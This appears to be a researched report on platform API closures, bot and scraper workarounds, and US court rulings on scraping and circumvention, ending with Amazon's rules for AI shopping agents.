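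One longer data series doesn't depend on the API. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly buy fake likes, comments and followers from commercial sellers and check how many remain after four weeks. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that the share remaining on X fell from 82% in 2022 to 62% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. X also removed 82% of the fake accounts the team identified in 2025.

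The improvement is large, but charging for the API is probably not the main cause. On YouTube, which made no comparable change to its API, the share fell from 90% to 56% over the same three years. The tests also measure how well a platform removes fake activity after it is delivered, and sellers were still able to deliver it. A fake X account cost little more than one euro cent in 2025, among the lowest prices of any platform in the tests. Sellers who charge that little are very unlikely to be paying $100 a month for each account they run.

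### X's rules by late 2026

X has kept adding restrictions since, mostly because of spam that language models write. In January 2026 it revoked the keys of apps that paid people to post, a business popular among cryptocurrency projects. ForkLog quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, predicting an improvement "once the bots realize they are no longer being paid". Unlike Musk's fee, this measure targeted bots through the companies that paid them. The bots themselves might never have used the API, but the companies did, and X could cancel their keys.

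In February, X stopped programs from replying to a post through the API unless the post's author had mentioned or quoted the program's account. X said that low-quality replies, often from language models, were flooding conversations (Roboin, *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits*, 2026). X then switched to charging per request. A post with a link now costs more than one without, according to OpenTweet (2026), which sells posting tools and so has an interest in the matter. Since April only enterprise customers have been able to like posts or follow accounts through the API.

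X's *Developer Guidelines*, as of late November 2026, set the rules for automation. An automated account must carry a label, say in its profile who runs it, and link to an account that a person manages. It may reply only to users who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. AI-written replies need X's approval in advance, even if they are helpful. Developers may not use X's data to train AI models, except X's own model, Grok. Scraping the site or automating a browser leads to permanent suspension.

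An honest operator who wants an agent to answer questions on X must therefore register, pay, label the account, name a responsible person and wait for approval. A spammer who automates a browser skips all of that and risks losing an account that cost about a cent. Such spammers were still active in July 2026, when X purged chatbot accounts that replied to other people's posts, according to the marketing company Relevant Audience. Bier said that most of these accounts had been posting about AI to attract paid promotions from AI companies.

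### Reddit and the price of Apollo

Reddit's API had been free, and volunteers had used it to build much of what made the site usable, including phone apps, moderation tools and bots. In April 2023 Reddit announced that heavy users of the API would have to pay from 1 July. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit didn't need to give its value to "some of the largest companies in the world for free", meaning companies that trained AI models on its conversations.

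Reddit tried to limit the charge to heavy users. According to Fortune (2023), it said that 98% of apps would stay free because they made no money and used little data. Moderation tools and bots were exempt, as were some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. But the heavy users included phone apps that thousands of people used all day.

The best known was Apollo, which one developer, Christian Selig, ran. Reddit asked for $12,000 per 50 million requests, or $0.24 per 1,000. Selig did the sum in a post that the blog 512 Pixels quotes. Apollo had made 7 billion requests the month before:

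$$\frac{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \times \$0.24 \approx \$1.7\text{ million a month, or } \$20\text{ million a year}$$

Even if Apollo had dropped everyone who used the app for free, subscriptions wouldn't have covered Reddit's fees. Reddit wanted 24 cents per 1,000 requests, and an average user made 344 requests a day, which comes to about $2.50 a month. A subscription cost less than half of that.

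The price seems to have had little to do with what it cost Reddit to serve the requests. Selig said the image-hosting site Imgur charged him $166 for the same number of requests. In his transcript of a call with Reddit, Selig treats the $20 million as Reddit's estimate of the income it was losing to Apollo, and half-jokingly offers to close the app for $10 million. Thousands of Reddit communities closed to visitors for days in protest, but Reddit kept the price. Apollo and another popular app, Reddit Is Fun, shut down at the end of June.

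Other apps, such as Relay and Narwhal, introduced subscriptions to cover Reddit's fees and lost the users who wouldn't pay. AI companies also paid, so the closure achieved Huffman's stated aim. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its data, and OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit a few months later.

Like a rate limit, a price per request mostly excludes those who earn little from each request. At Reddit's price, an agent that made as many requests as an Apollo user would cost its owner about eight cents a day. That is too much for idle browsing but very little for running an errand or committing fraud.

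### What a before-and-after comparison misses

The effect on Reddit's bots is easier to trace, because Reddit users label them. When a bot comments, people often reply "good bot" or "bad bot". Two websites have counted these votes, though one stopped in 2023. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) retrieved everything posted by the 3,389 accounts with at least ten such votes. The bots started a burst of new threads just before 1 July 2023. Immediately afterwards, the number of new threads fell almost to zero. It then partly recovered, but declined again through 2024 and 2025.

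Sun and colleagues' data, which go back to 2005, show that the number of active bots had been falling since early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced the new prices. A chart that began in 2023 would omit most of that decline and make the prices look decisive. Some of the bots that disappeared after July 2023 would have disappeared anyway, but nobody can say how many without knowing how the earlier decline would have continued. Some bots also took part in the protest at about the same time, so part of the dip may reflect a strike. Sun and colleagues also relied on an archive that volunteers had built mainly through Reddit's own API, so a gap in data collection could look like a pause in posting.

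The comparison also excludes any bot that users didn't recognise as one. Language models make automated accounts harder to spot, and programs that only read Reddit leave no posts to count. Sun and colleagues warn that their figures are not evidence that automation on Reddit has decreased.

Some of the bot activity moved to AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot, which now produces about ten times as much activity as all the other identified bots combined. When AutoModerator is included, the decline in bot comments disappears. Reddit adopted it around 2015, so the 2023 API prices didn't start this shift, though they may have encouraged it.

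To isolate the effect of a closure, a study would need a similar platform that kept its API open over the same period, and a way to count bots without using the API or relying on people to notice them. The YouTube figures provide a crude version of that comparison, but nobody seems to have had such a count.

### What researchers did without access

Academics who study Twitter can't easily switch to another platform, and they publish their work, so their reaction is unusually well documented. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (*RIP Twitter API*, 2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number of studies per year had typically grown by about 25%. According to Fabio Giglietto's notes on the paper, it grew by only 0.6% in 2023 and then fell by 13% in 2024.

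If the earlier growth had continued for those two years, the 2024 total would have been about 78% higher. That figure overstates the closure's effect, because growth of 25% a year couldn't have lasted forever and some researchers lost interest in Twitter as its users left. But Murtfeldt and colleagues think much of the work published in 2024 used data from before the closure, so the full effect probably hadn't appeared yet.

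Mimizuka and colleagues asked researchers what they were doing now that platforms had closed their APIs, in a survey with 180 responses and interviews with 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. Platforms still formally offered access, partly because an EU law obliges large platforms to share public data with researchers. By the time of the survey, X had accepted nine of 31 applications, rejected nine and not yet decided on the other 13. TikTok had rejected ten of 21 and accepted none. One interviewee applied to Reddit in 2023 and never got an answer, and another learned of his rejection only because a Reddit employee mentioned at a workshop that the decisions had been made.

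Researchers approved to use TikTok's API still reported server errors and missing videos. One requested a politician's videos from a single month and got 10, then 9 when he repeated the query, while the app showed 12.

Many people in the interviews had therefore turned to other routes:

- Some scraped the websites. This gave them current posts but little history, and the code could stop working at any time.
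- Some bought data from commercial vendors, or used tools built by such firms, if they had the budget.
- Some went back to data they had collected before the closure.

Mimizuka and colleagues also describe earlier projects that relied on data donation, in which volunteers give researchers copies of their own data. Volunteers consent by donating, but researchers may have to pay them.

Some interviewees changed what they studied instead. One US researcher stopped studying X because he objected to supporting the company, and another gave TikTok a lower priority because its data couldn't answer his question. Several saw an advantage in the change, because free data had long led researchers to treat Twitter as a stand-in for the whole internet. A researcher told Columbia Journalism Review that colleagues were moving to platforms that still had some kind of API, though none offered as much data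 as Twitter had.

The sample consists of volunteers, mostly from Europe and the United States, so the proportions mean little, but the reasons people gave are more informative. One researcher said that scraping "is not a crime, but it does go against the terms", and limited herself to forums that anyone can read without logging in. Others avoided scraping because they weren't sure it was ethical. Access terms restrained these people, who belong to universities and publish under their own names, even where a server couldn't enforce the terms. They would not restrain an anonymous company collecting the same pages to sell.

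### Customers' passwords and customers' keys

Banks had the same conflict earlier, over more sensitive data. From about 2000, budgeting apps could show customers all their accounts in one place, although most banks had no API for this. The customer typed their bank username and password into the app. A bank-data firm such as Yodlee, or later Plaid, used these credentials to log in as the customer and copy balances and transactions from the bank's web pages, which is called screen scraping. This looked to the bank like the customer logging in, as it does when an agent works in the customer's own browser.

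Banks disliked this partly for commercial reasons and partly because the data firms held large numbers of passwords, each of which gave full access to an account. A customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. But when a bank blocked the logins, it also broke apps that its customers had chosen to use.

Negotiated access largely replaced passwords, at least at the big US banks. Under a 2018 agreement between JPMorgan Chase and Plaid, customers log in with the bank itself, and the bank gives Plaid a token much like the ones Shopify issues to agents. Plaid no longer needs the password, and customers can see which apps have access and revoke one app's access without affecting the others. The agreement also gave Plaid a more reliable connection and let the bank see who was collecting which data.

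Once the data firms depended on its API, JPMorgan could also charge them for it. In 2025 it told them that it intended to, and in September it and Plaid announced a renewed agreement that included an undisclosed price. US rules on whether a bank may charge for such access were in dispute at the time. Plaid's position resembled the hold-up problem in Zhang and Xu's model, since it had spent years moving its connections to the bank's system before the bank sought payment. Returning to passwords would have meant rebuilding a method that banks had become better at blocking.

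Customers kept sharing their bank data with apps, but over about two decades banks moved that sharing from a hidden route to one they could monitor, revoke and eventually charge for.

After Reddit's 2023 API changes, some users kept reading Reddit in third-party apps for free by supplying their own API keys. Reddit allowed each key 100 free requests a minute. An app that used one key for all its users far exceeded this limit, but one person's reading stayed well within it. Enthusiasts therefore modified several apps that had shut down, including Apollo, so that each user could enter a personal key.

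This workaround depended on anyone being able to get an API key. In November 2025 Reddit ended self-service registration and began reviewing each request for API access, which makes the workaround much harder for newcomers. The modified apps had appealed mainly to people willing to install unofficial software. Reddit tolerated or overlooked a few enthusiasts, while most of Apollo's users had to choose between another app and the official one. Reddit has since shifted its attention to user accounts. Sun and colleagues note that it has introduced stricter account rules in response to AI, and press reports in March 2026 said that it might ask some users to show their faces to prove they are human.

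Closing the APIs also helped firms that scrape websites and sell the results, because they could now sell data that platforms had once given away. One researcher whom Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed used a purchased TikTok dataset to check the official API's mistakes. X and Reddit have both sued such firms, and the firms have stayed in business. A buyer of scraped data never contacts the platform, so the platform has no key to revoke and can't tell from its logs who the data were for.

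### Which closures held

Facebook's ban on posting through apps held, as did Twitter's ban on rival apps and, for most users, Reddit's closure of Apollo. In all of these cases the software needed continuous access to the platform. Someone who wants to reply to a friend on Twitter today can't do it with yesterday's copy of the site, and no other company could deliver the reply. The developers were also easy to find because they sold their apps under their own names in app stores, so they couldn't disguise a large service as ordinary visitors for long. A platform could cut off all of an app's users by revoking one key.

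People still got around API closures where a copy of the data was enough, as in research and AI training, because a scraper needs to succeed only once and can then share or sell what it has collected. Operators also got around closures where they could buy new identities for about a cent each. Banks couldn't enforce their closures until they offered data firms a better alternative, because customers were willing to hand over their passwords.

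An AI agent that shops or posts for its user needs the live platform, as Apollo did, but it can switch to the website if it loses API access, because a language model can work out how to use a page it has never seen. Apollo's users had no practical equivalent, because somebody would have had to write and constantly repair a program that clicked through Reddit's website. The platform can't stop an agent on its website by revoking one key, and if the agent runs in the customer's own browser, the platform faces the same problem banks did when customers gave their passwords to Yodlee.

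## What the courts decided about scraping

A scraper copies a platform's pages without using a key that the platform could revoke, so if technical blocks fail, the platform can only sue. Since 2016, platforms have argued in US courts that scrapers broke into their computers, broke a contract, overloaded their servers or bypassed technical access controls. Most of the defendants were companies that sell data or scraping tools, not operators of AI agents. But the rulings depended on facts that also vary between agents, such as whether the scraper had logged in, whether the platform had told it to stay away and whether it disguised itself.

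Many of these rulings came early in a case. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint assumes its factual claims are true, so a platform that gets past this stage still has to prove them.

### The letter to Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who each brought in a hundred friends. If a Facebook user agreed, Power's software sent invitations through that person's Facebook account. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and continued into January.

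Facebook sued under the CFAA, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Power argued that the account holders had authorised it. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of the western United States, was willing to accept that argument for the period before the letter but not after it. The judges held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't violate the CFAA by itself, but that continuing to access the site after its owner has expressly withdrawn permission does. They compared Power to a man whose friend lets him fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box. If the bank throws him out for carrying a shotgun, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in.

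The trial court then ordered Power and its founder to pay about $80,000 and permanently barred them from accessing Facebook without permission. The order can't have changed what Power did, because the company had closed in 2011.

An AI agent also works with an account holder's permission, so the ruling seems to give platforms a strong claim against agents. But how far it applies depends on whose computer contacts the platform. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the judges focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers. That assumption fits an agent in a cloud browser, which connects from the operator's machines. It fits an agent in the customer's own browser less well, and in August 2026 the same appeals court distinguished Power Ventures on this ground in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. In 2022, a trial judge in Meta's suit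 against BrandTotal had similarly declined to treat a browser extension as accessing Facebook's servers when it collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

### hiQ's injunction

hiQ Labs collected public profiles from LinkedIn and sold employers analyses of their staff, including predictions of who was likely to leave. On 23 May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter. Two weeks later hiQ sued LinkedIn and asked the court to declare the scraping lawful.

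In August 2017 a judge granted hiQ a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. The order required LinkedIn to let hiQ reach public profiles and to remove any technical barriers against it. LinkedIn appealed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019.

LinkedIn's letter was much like the one that had led to Power's defeat, but Facebook's pages had been behind a login, while anybody could read the LinkedIn profiles that hiQ copied. The judges reasoned that permission only matters where a visitor needs it, so a platform can't withdraw one reader's authorisation to see a page that is open to everyone.

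LinkedIn took the case to the Supreme Court, which was about to decide another dispute over the CFAA.

### Van Buren and the gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for work. His department forbade such searches, and prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) with exceeding his authorised access. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* explains that the Supreme Court rejected this reading of the law in 2021 because making it a federal crime to break a computer-use policy would turn millions of otherwise law-abiding people into criminals.

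The court proposed a simpler test, which it called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The gate is up if a person may enter a computer, or a particular area of it, and down if they may not. If the gate is up, entering for a bad purpose doesn't violate the CFAA. Van Buren could open the database, so he had not exceeded his access. An employee would exceed hers by breaking into a folder that is closed to her.

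In a footnote, the court left open whether only a technical barrier such as a password counts as a gate, or whether a contract can too. If a contract can, a platform might be able to make a ban on AI agents enforceable under the CFAA just by writing it into its terms. Power Ventures points the other way, since the Ninth Circuit had held that breaking terms of use isn't enough to violate the CFAA.

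The Supreme Court set aside the 2019 ruling for hiQ and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of Van Buren. In April 2022 the judges reached the same result, reasoning that a public web page has no barrier to access. They also warned that letting social media companies decide who may use public data they don't own would risk "the possible creation of information monopolies".

The judges in hiQ v. LinkedIn only had to decide whether hiQ's case was strong enough to keep its preliminary injunction. They thought it likely that reading public pages needs no authorisation, and no later stage of the case tested that conclusion. Lawyers often cite the decision as a holding that scraping public pages is lawful under the CFAA, which slightly overstates it.

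### Why hiQ lost anyway

By 2022 hiQ had gone out of business. According to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, the trial court dissolved the injunction in August, four months after hiQ won on appeal. LinkedIn had filed new counterclaims, including one for breach of contract.

LinkedIn's user agreement banned scraping and fake accounts. hiQ had scraped the site, and its contractors had used fake accounts to view pages that required a login. In November 2022, according to National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*, the trial court ruled that LinkedIn could enforce both bans. The judge left some issues for trial, including hiQ's defence that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years without objecting. But he decided to penalise hiQ for failing to preserve evidence, which would have hurt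 its case before a jury.

hiQ settled a month later. Under hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment* (2022), the court entered judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and permanently barred it from:

- collecting data from LinkedIn by automated means without written permission, whether logged in or not;
- creating or using accounts with fake identities;
- using or selling the data it had collected, or tools built from its code.

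hiQ also had to delete its software and data. The agreement lists them by name, and a few of the names, such as "banned_proxy_details" and "cookies_for_proxies", suggest that hiQ had been keeping track of which disguised connections LinkedIn blocked.

People remember the case as a victory for scraping because hiQ won both appeals, but those appeals concerned only the temporary order. The CFAA restricts who may access a site. LinkedIn could separately enforce a promise not to copy its profiles, even though viewing them required no password. The fake accounts weakened hiQ's position further because they gave it access to pages behind the login, where the ruling on public pages didn't protect it.

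hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, but ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) notes that this sets no precedent, because the parties agreed it between themselves. The outcome is odd. Other scrapers can still rely on the appeal ruling that hiQ won, while hiQ itself may not scrape even a public profile.

### Bright Data and the limits of contract

After hiQ, the obvious option for a platform was to sue scrapers for breach of contract. Meta and X each brought such a claim against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped datasets, scraping tools and connections through other people's IP addresses. Both lost in 2024, for different reasons.

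In January 2024 Edward Chen, the judge who had enforced LinkedIn's agreement, ruled in Meta's case against Bright Data that Meta's terms governed people's use of its services as account holders and did not stop anyone from collecting public pages while logged out. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta couldn't show that the company had logged in to scrape. Meta dropped the rest of its case the following month. In principle a platform can avoid this problem by rewriting its terms to cover every visitor.

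X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose", and X said they applied to anybody who viewed the site. Courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor never clicked to accept. But in May 2024 Judge William Alsup held that X's terms did bind Bright Data, because it knew what they said and kept scraping. By the same reasoning, a cease-and-desist letter can be useful even where it can't make the CFAA apply, because it can prove that an operator knew the terms.

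X still lost in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2024) separated X's claims about access to its servers from its claims about copying. The access claims failed because X had described no real damage. In California, neither a breach of contract that causes no loss nor a harmless intrusion on someone's property is grounds for a suit. The judge refused to assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person does. A scraper may burden the server less, since it can request only the item it needs and skip the images and scripts that a browser loads.

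The copying claims failed because of copyright law. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, so they can still license the same posts to others. The licence doesn't let X stop anyone else from copying the posts. X claimed that right anyway in its terms, which required its consent for any copying. X could have asked users for ownership of their posts, but that would have risked the legal protections platforms have for content that other people provide.

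The judge held that federal copyright law preempts (overrides) contract terms used in this way because they conflict with it in three respects. X's terms forbid people to copy a photo even if the photographer wants them to. They also forbid fair use, which is copying that the law allows without the owner's permission. X was also charging for facts, such as follower counts, that nobody owns.

Judges in that part of California had usually asked the narrower question of whether a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. Contract claims mostly survive that test, because they require a promise and copyright claims don't. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* praises the order for applying a test of conflict with copyright law instead, but describes it as one of very few to do so. Another judge could easily decide differently, since the same court had enforced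 a very similar ban against hiQ only 18 months earlier.

### X's second attempt

The judge let X try again, and in November 2024 it did better. This time X gave figures, alleging that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its traffic overall, but 10 to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. X said the scrapers requested old or obscure content that it doesn't keep ready for quick access, which overloaded the servers that handled those requests. It said it spent more than $100 million a year on extra capacity as a result. Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, ruled that these allegations, if true, amounted to trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with somebody's belongings.

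X also now alleged that Bright Data had created fake accounts, moved between millions of IP addresses and returned after X blocked it. Those allegations supported a claim of fraudulent business practices. The judge revived the contract claims about access because X had now described a loss, both from the strain on its servers and from the API fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid. This gives a platform that closes its API and charges for access a way to calculate its losses from evasion, although the judge warned that the evidence might not support the theory.

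The copying claims remained dismissed. The judge borrowed an example from a dispute between two ticket sellers some 20 years earlier. If a company had had a secretary write down the facts on a website by hand, nobody could have complained, and using a program to do it makes no difference.

X also added claims under the CFAA and the copyright rules on digital locks. The judge allowed these claims without examining them because Bright Data had saved its objections for later. Neither order appears to have been appealed, and neither was a final judgment of the kind a losing side can normally appeal.

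A single agent is unlikely to commit trespass to chattels, because it loads few pages and doesn't impair the servers. A company that runs millions of agents might. However, the $100 million in X's case was what all scrapers together cost it, and X would have had to prove how much of that Bright Data caused.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's suit against Anthropic, filed in a California state court in June 2025, also centres on the conflict between contracts and copyright. Reddit accuses Anthropic of training its Claude models on users' posts that it scraped without permission. Reddit didn't sue for copyright infringement, presumably because its users own most of those posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists five claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at somebody's expense), trespass to chattels, interference with contracts and unfair competition.

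Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), the judge relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and its technical safeguards. The decision is in tension with the ruling against X from the same federal court.

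The March ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so Anthropic could raise its copyright preemption argument again. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that the two companies argued the issue for nearly two hours before a San Francisco judge on 12 August. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet. If Reddit wins, a platform could use its contract to charge AI companies for posts the platform doesn't own, which the judge in X's case wanted to prevent.

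### Digital locks and copyright

Some platforms have turned to Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with DVD and software piracy in mind. A claim under it does not depend on the scraper having logged in or agreed to a contract. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it forbids supplying tools to do so. The platforms argue that bot detection is such a measure.

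In December 2025, a New York judge held in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that a robots.txt file does not effectively control access to a website's content. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes the decision as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025, gives each visitor's browser a small test and blocks visitors that seem automated. SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff, gets around it and sells Google's search results to customers including Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that, according to Google, SerpApi passes the test once with a request that looks genuine, then shares the resulting pass with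 machines around the world. Google says this produces hundreds of millions of fake searches a day.

SerpApi's customers pay about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, compared with $5 for Google's own search API. Google has in effect created SerpApi's market by restricting its own API, which allows only 10,000 searches a day, accepts no new customers and closes in January 2027.

Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025, and Google sued SerpApi in December. Both suits concerned the same technical barrier to scraping. In July 2026, two judges reached opposite results within two weeks of each other.

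### Google's failure and Reddit's success

The judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted Google's argument that faking a browser, rotating IP addresses and solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from bots) can count as circumvention. But the barrier being circumvented has to protect a copyrighted work, and she held that ordinary search results, meaning links, snippets and facts, aren't copyrighted works. She dismissed that part of the suit permanently on 20 July.

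The judge let Google rewrite the other part of its claim, which concerned material it licenses, such as photographs in the boxes beside its search results. Section 1201 protects a lock such as SearchGuard only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google hadn't shown that the owners of this material had authorised SearchGuard.

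The second version of Google's claims relied heavily on its licence from Reddit. PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* quotes an allegation that Reddit had "specifically asked Google to employ technical measures" against scrapers. Google also cited two unidentified licensing partners and its own privacy policy. SerpApi replied that none of these documents mentioned bots or SearchGuard. In *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time*, it added that the only specific works Google had identified were two old photographs of baseball players, both out of copyright.

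On 9 November the judge dismissed this version as well. Google had until 30 November to file a third, and missing the deadline would end the case for good, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. Schwartz also stresses that the judge found only that Google hadn't identified what its lock protected or who had asked for it, and did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

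In New York, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. SerpApi had taken Reddit's posts from Google's results pages, not from Reddit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge reasoned that some snippets of the posts run to several sentences, which is long enough for copyright to apply. Reddit's users had given it broad rights over their posts, and its agreement with Google required protection against unauthorised access. He considered these facts enough to suggest that the copyright owners had authorised access controls, even if nobody had approved Google's SearchGuard by name.

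SerpApi and Perplexity objected that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person can open. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition, which lets the residents of a house in but still controls access because it keeps others out.

Engelmayer distinguished Google's first complaint because Reddit had described the actual terms of its licence. The two judges still disagree, because Google then relied on the same licence in the second version of its complaint and lost. Neither judge has to follow the other, and the appeals courts above them haven't settled the question.

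The same technical barrier can therefore count under one law and not under another. In X's case, Alsup wrote that CAPTCHAs and rate limits don't make public posts any less public, which fits the Ninth Circuit's view that a public page has no gate under the CFAA. Under section 1201, a test that anyone can pass by hand may still count as an access control. An agent that poses as an ordinary browser to get past bot detection could therefore violate section 1201 without violating the CFAA.

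### The maker of the tool and its user

The judge in Reddit's case also found that both the company that builds a scraper and the company that uses it could be responsible. Section 1201 prohibits both supplying tools for circumvention, which covers SerpApi, and circumvention itself. Perplexity might have broken the second rule, because it chose the searches and, according to Reddit, ran them itself. So an operator might not escape liability just by buying its access from a supplier.

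Reddit had no obvious contract claim, because the companies had collected its posts from Google. The judge dismissed its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were in substance copyright claims. Four months earlier, the federal judge in California had allowed both kinds of claim in the Anthropic case.

In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software bought up tickets for popular concerts before the public could. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he has always understood that ticket brokers ran the software themselves, and that RMG relayed their requests through its own IP addresses to avoid blocks. If so, the court held a toolmaker responsible for its customers' purchases. Goldman suspects that a provider's liability will depend on how much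 it helps its customers, and that nobody yet knows how much help makes it liable.

### Enforceable rules and deterred scrapers

These rulings show which rules a court will enforce, but not how much scraping they prevented. Power and hiQ had both closed before courts issued the final orders against them, so neither was still scraping. Nobody counted how many other scrapers quit after reading about the orders, or how many started after hiQ won on appeal.

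Cease-and-desist letters didn't deter the companies that ended up in court. Power changed its IP addresses. Reddit (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit posts rose forty-fold after it sent its letter. But these companies are a biased sample, because an operator that complies with a letter is rarely sued.

SerpApi said during the Google case that its service hadn't changed. Even if scraping of Google has since fallen, the courts may not be the reason, because Schwartz reports that Google has been blocking many scrapers by other means.

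A huge penalty may not deter a small company more than a moderate one. Damages under section 1201 start at $200 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi multiplied that minimum by Google's count of its searches and got $7.06 trillion. SerpApi's revenue is a few million dollars a year, so it could never pay more than a tiny fraction of that sum, and an order to stop would matter much more to it than the damages.

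The rulings may have changed how platforms behave more than how scrapers do. Courts protect pages behind a login much more reliably than public pages, which gives platforms a reason to put their content behind one. X told the court that since July 2023 people have had to register and log in to see most of the site's content. This requirement strengthens X's position against scrapers, but it also shuts out readers without accounts.

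By late 2026, the main legal theories reached about this far:

| Theory | Public pages | Logged-in pages | Evaded barriers | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer trespass (CFAA) | Probably not | Yes, after the platform expressly withdraws permission | Unsettled if the page is otherwise public | Whoever accesses the platform's servers |
| Breach of contract | Sometimes, but copyright law may override a ban on copying | Yes, if the breach caused a loss | Yes, if the breach caused a loss | Anyone who accepted the terms, or knew them and carried on |
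| Trespass to chattels | Only if the visits impair the servers | Same | Same | Heavy users, and perhaps their suppliers |
| Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Courts disagree | Courts disagree | Courts disagree | Companies that profit from the content |
| Circumvention (DMCA) | Only behind a technical barrier | Little tested | Yes, if the barrier protects copyrighted works with the owners' authority | Both the maker and the user of the tool |
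| Copyright infringement | Yes, unless the copying is fair use | Same | Makes no difference | Anyone who copies, but usually only the copyright owner can sue |

An agent that buys a sweater fits this table poorly because it copies very little and puts almost no load on the shop's servers. That leaves the shop mainly with claims under the CFAA and for breach of contract. For the contract claim, the shop would have to show a loss, which is difficult when the agent has paid full price.

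## Amazon's attempts to keep out shopping agents

Perplexity's browser, Comet, can buy items from inside a customer's Amazon account. Since 2024 Amazon has tried to keep Perplexity's shopping agents off its site with a private agreement, written terms, a technical block, a formal letter and a lawsuit. Amazon used all of these measures against one operator within two years, so the dispute allows a closer comparison between them than the scraping cases do.

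### Amazon's rules for agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as any software or service that acts autonomously, or partly so, for a person or company. That covers Comet, but also a simple script that reorders printer ink. Anyone who uses an agent on Amazon, or allows or enables its use, has to make sure that it:

- puts "Agent/" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request;
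- doesn't hide that it is automated, for instance by imitating the speed of human typing or solving CAPTCHAs;
- answers truthfully if the site asks whether it is human;
- stays away if Amazon has told it to, and doesn't get around blocks.

Wang and colleagues recognised browser agents by signs such as pasting text into a field all at once. Amazon's rule against imitating people protects these signs, because an operator that trained its agent to type like a person would break the company's terms.

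Amazon also reserves the right to limit how an agent uses the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, a law firm's note on the case, describes the terms as confining agents to public pages, outside customers' accounts. No clause in the May 2025 terms contains this restriction, so Amazon probably imposed it under its general right to limit agents. The version of 5 May 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, still contained the rules on identification and evasion.

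An operator gains nothing by complying. The terms don't specify what an agent must do to be allowed in, and identifying the agent would give Amazon the means to refuse it. Amazon told the court that it could block Comet's agent if the user-agent string identified it.

In March 2026 Amazon extended its rules on agents to the businesses that sell through its site. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced an Agent Policy under which sellers' agents must identify themselves, follow the policy and stop if Amazon asks. Any seller who kept selling after March 4 accepted the policy. Several sellers were unsure what it covered. One asked about the software that fetches new orders and sends back tracking numbers, and another about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. These rules should be much easier to enforce than the ones for shoppers' agents,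 because a seller has a registered account and an income that Amazon can suspend.

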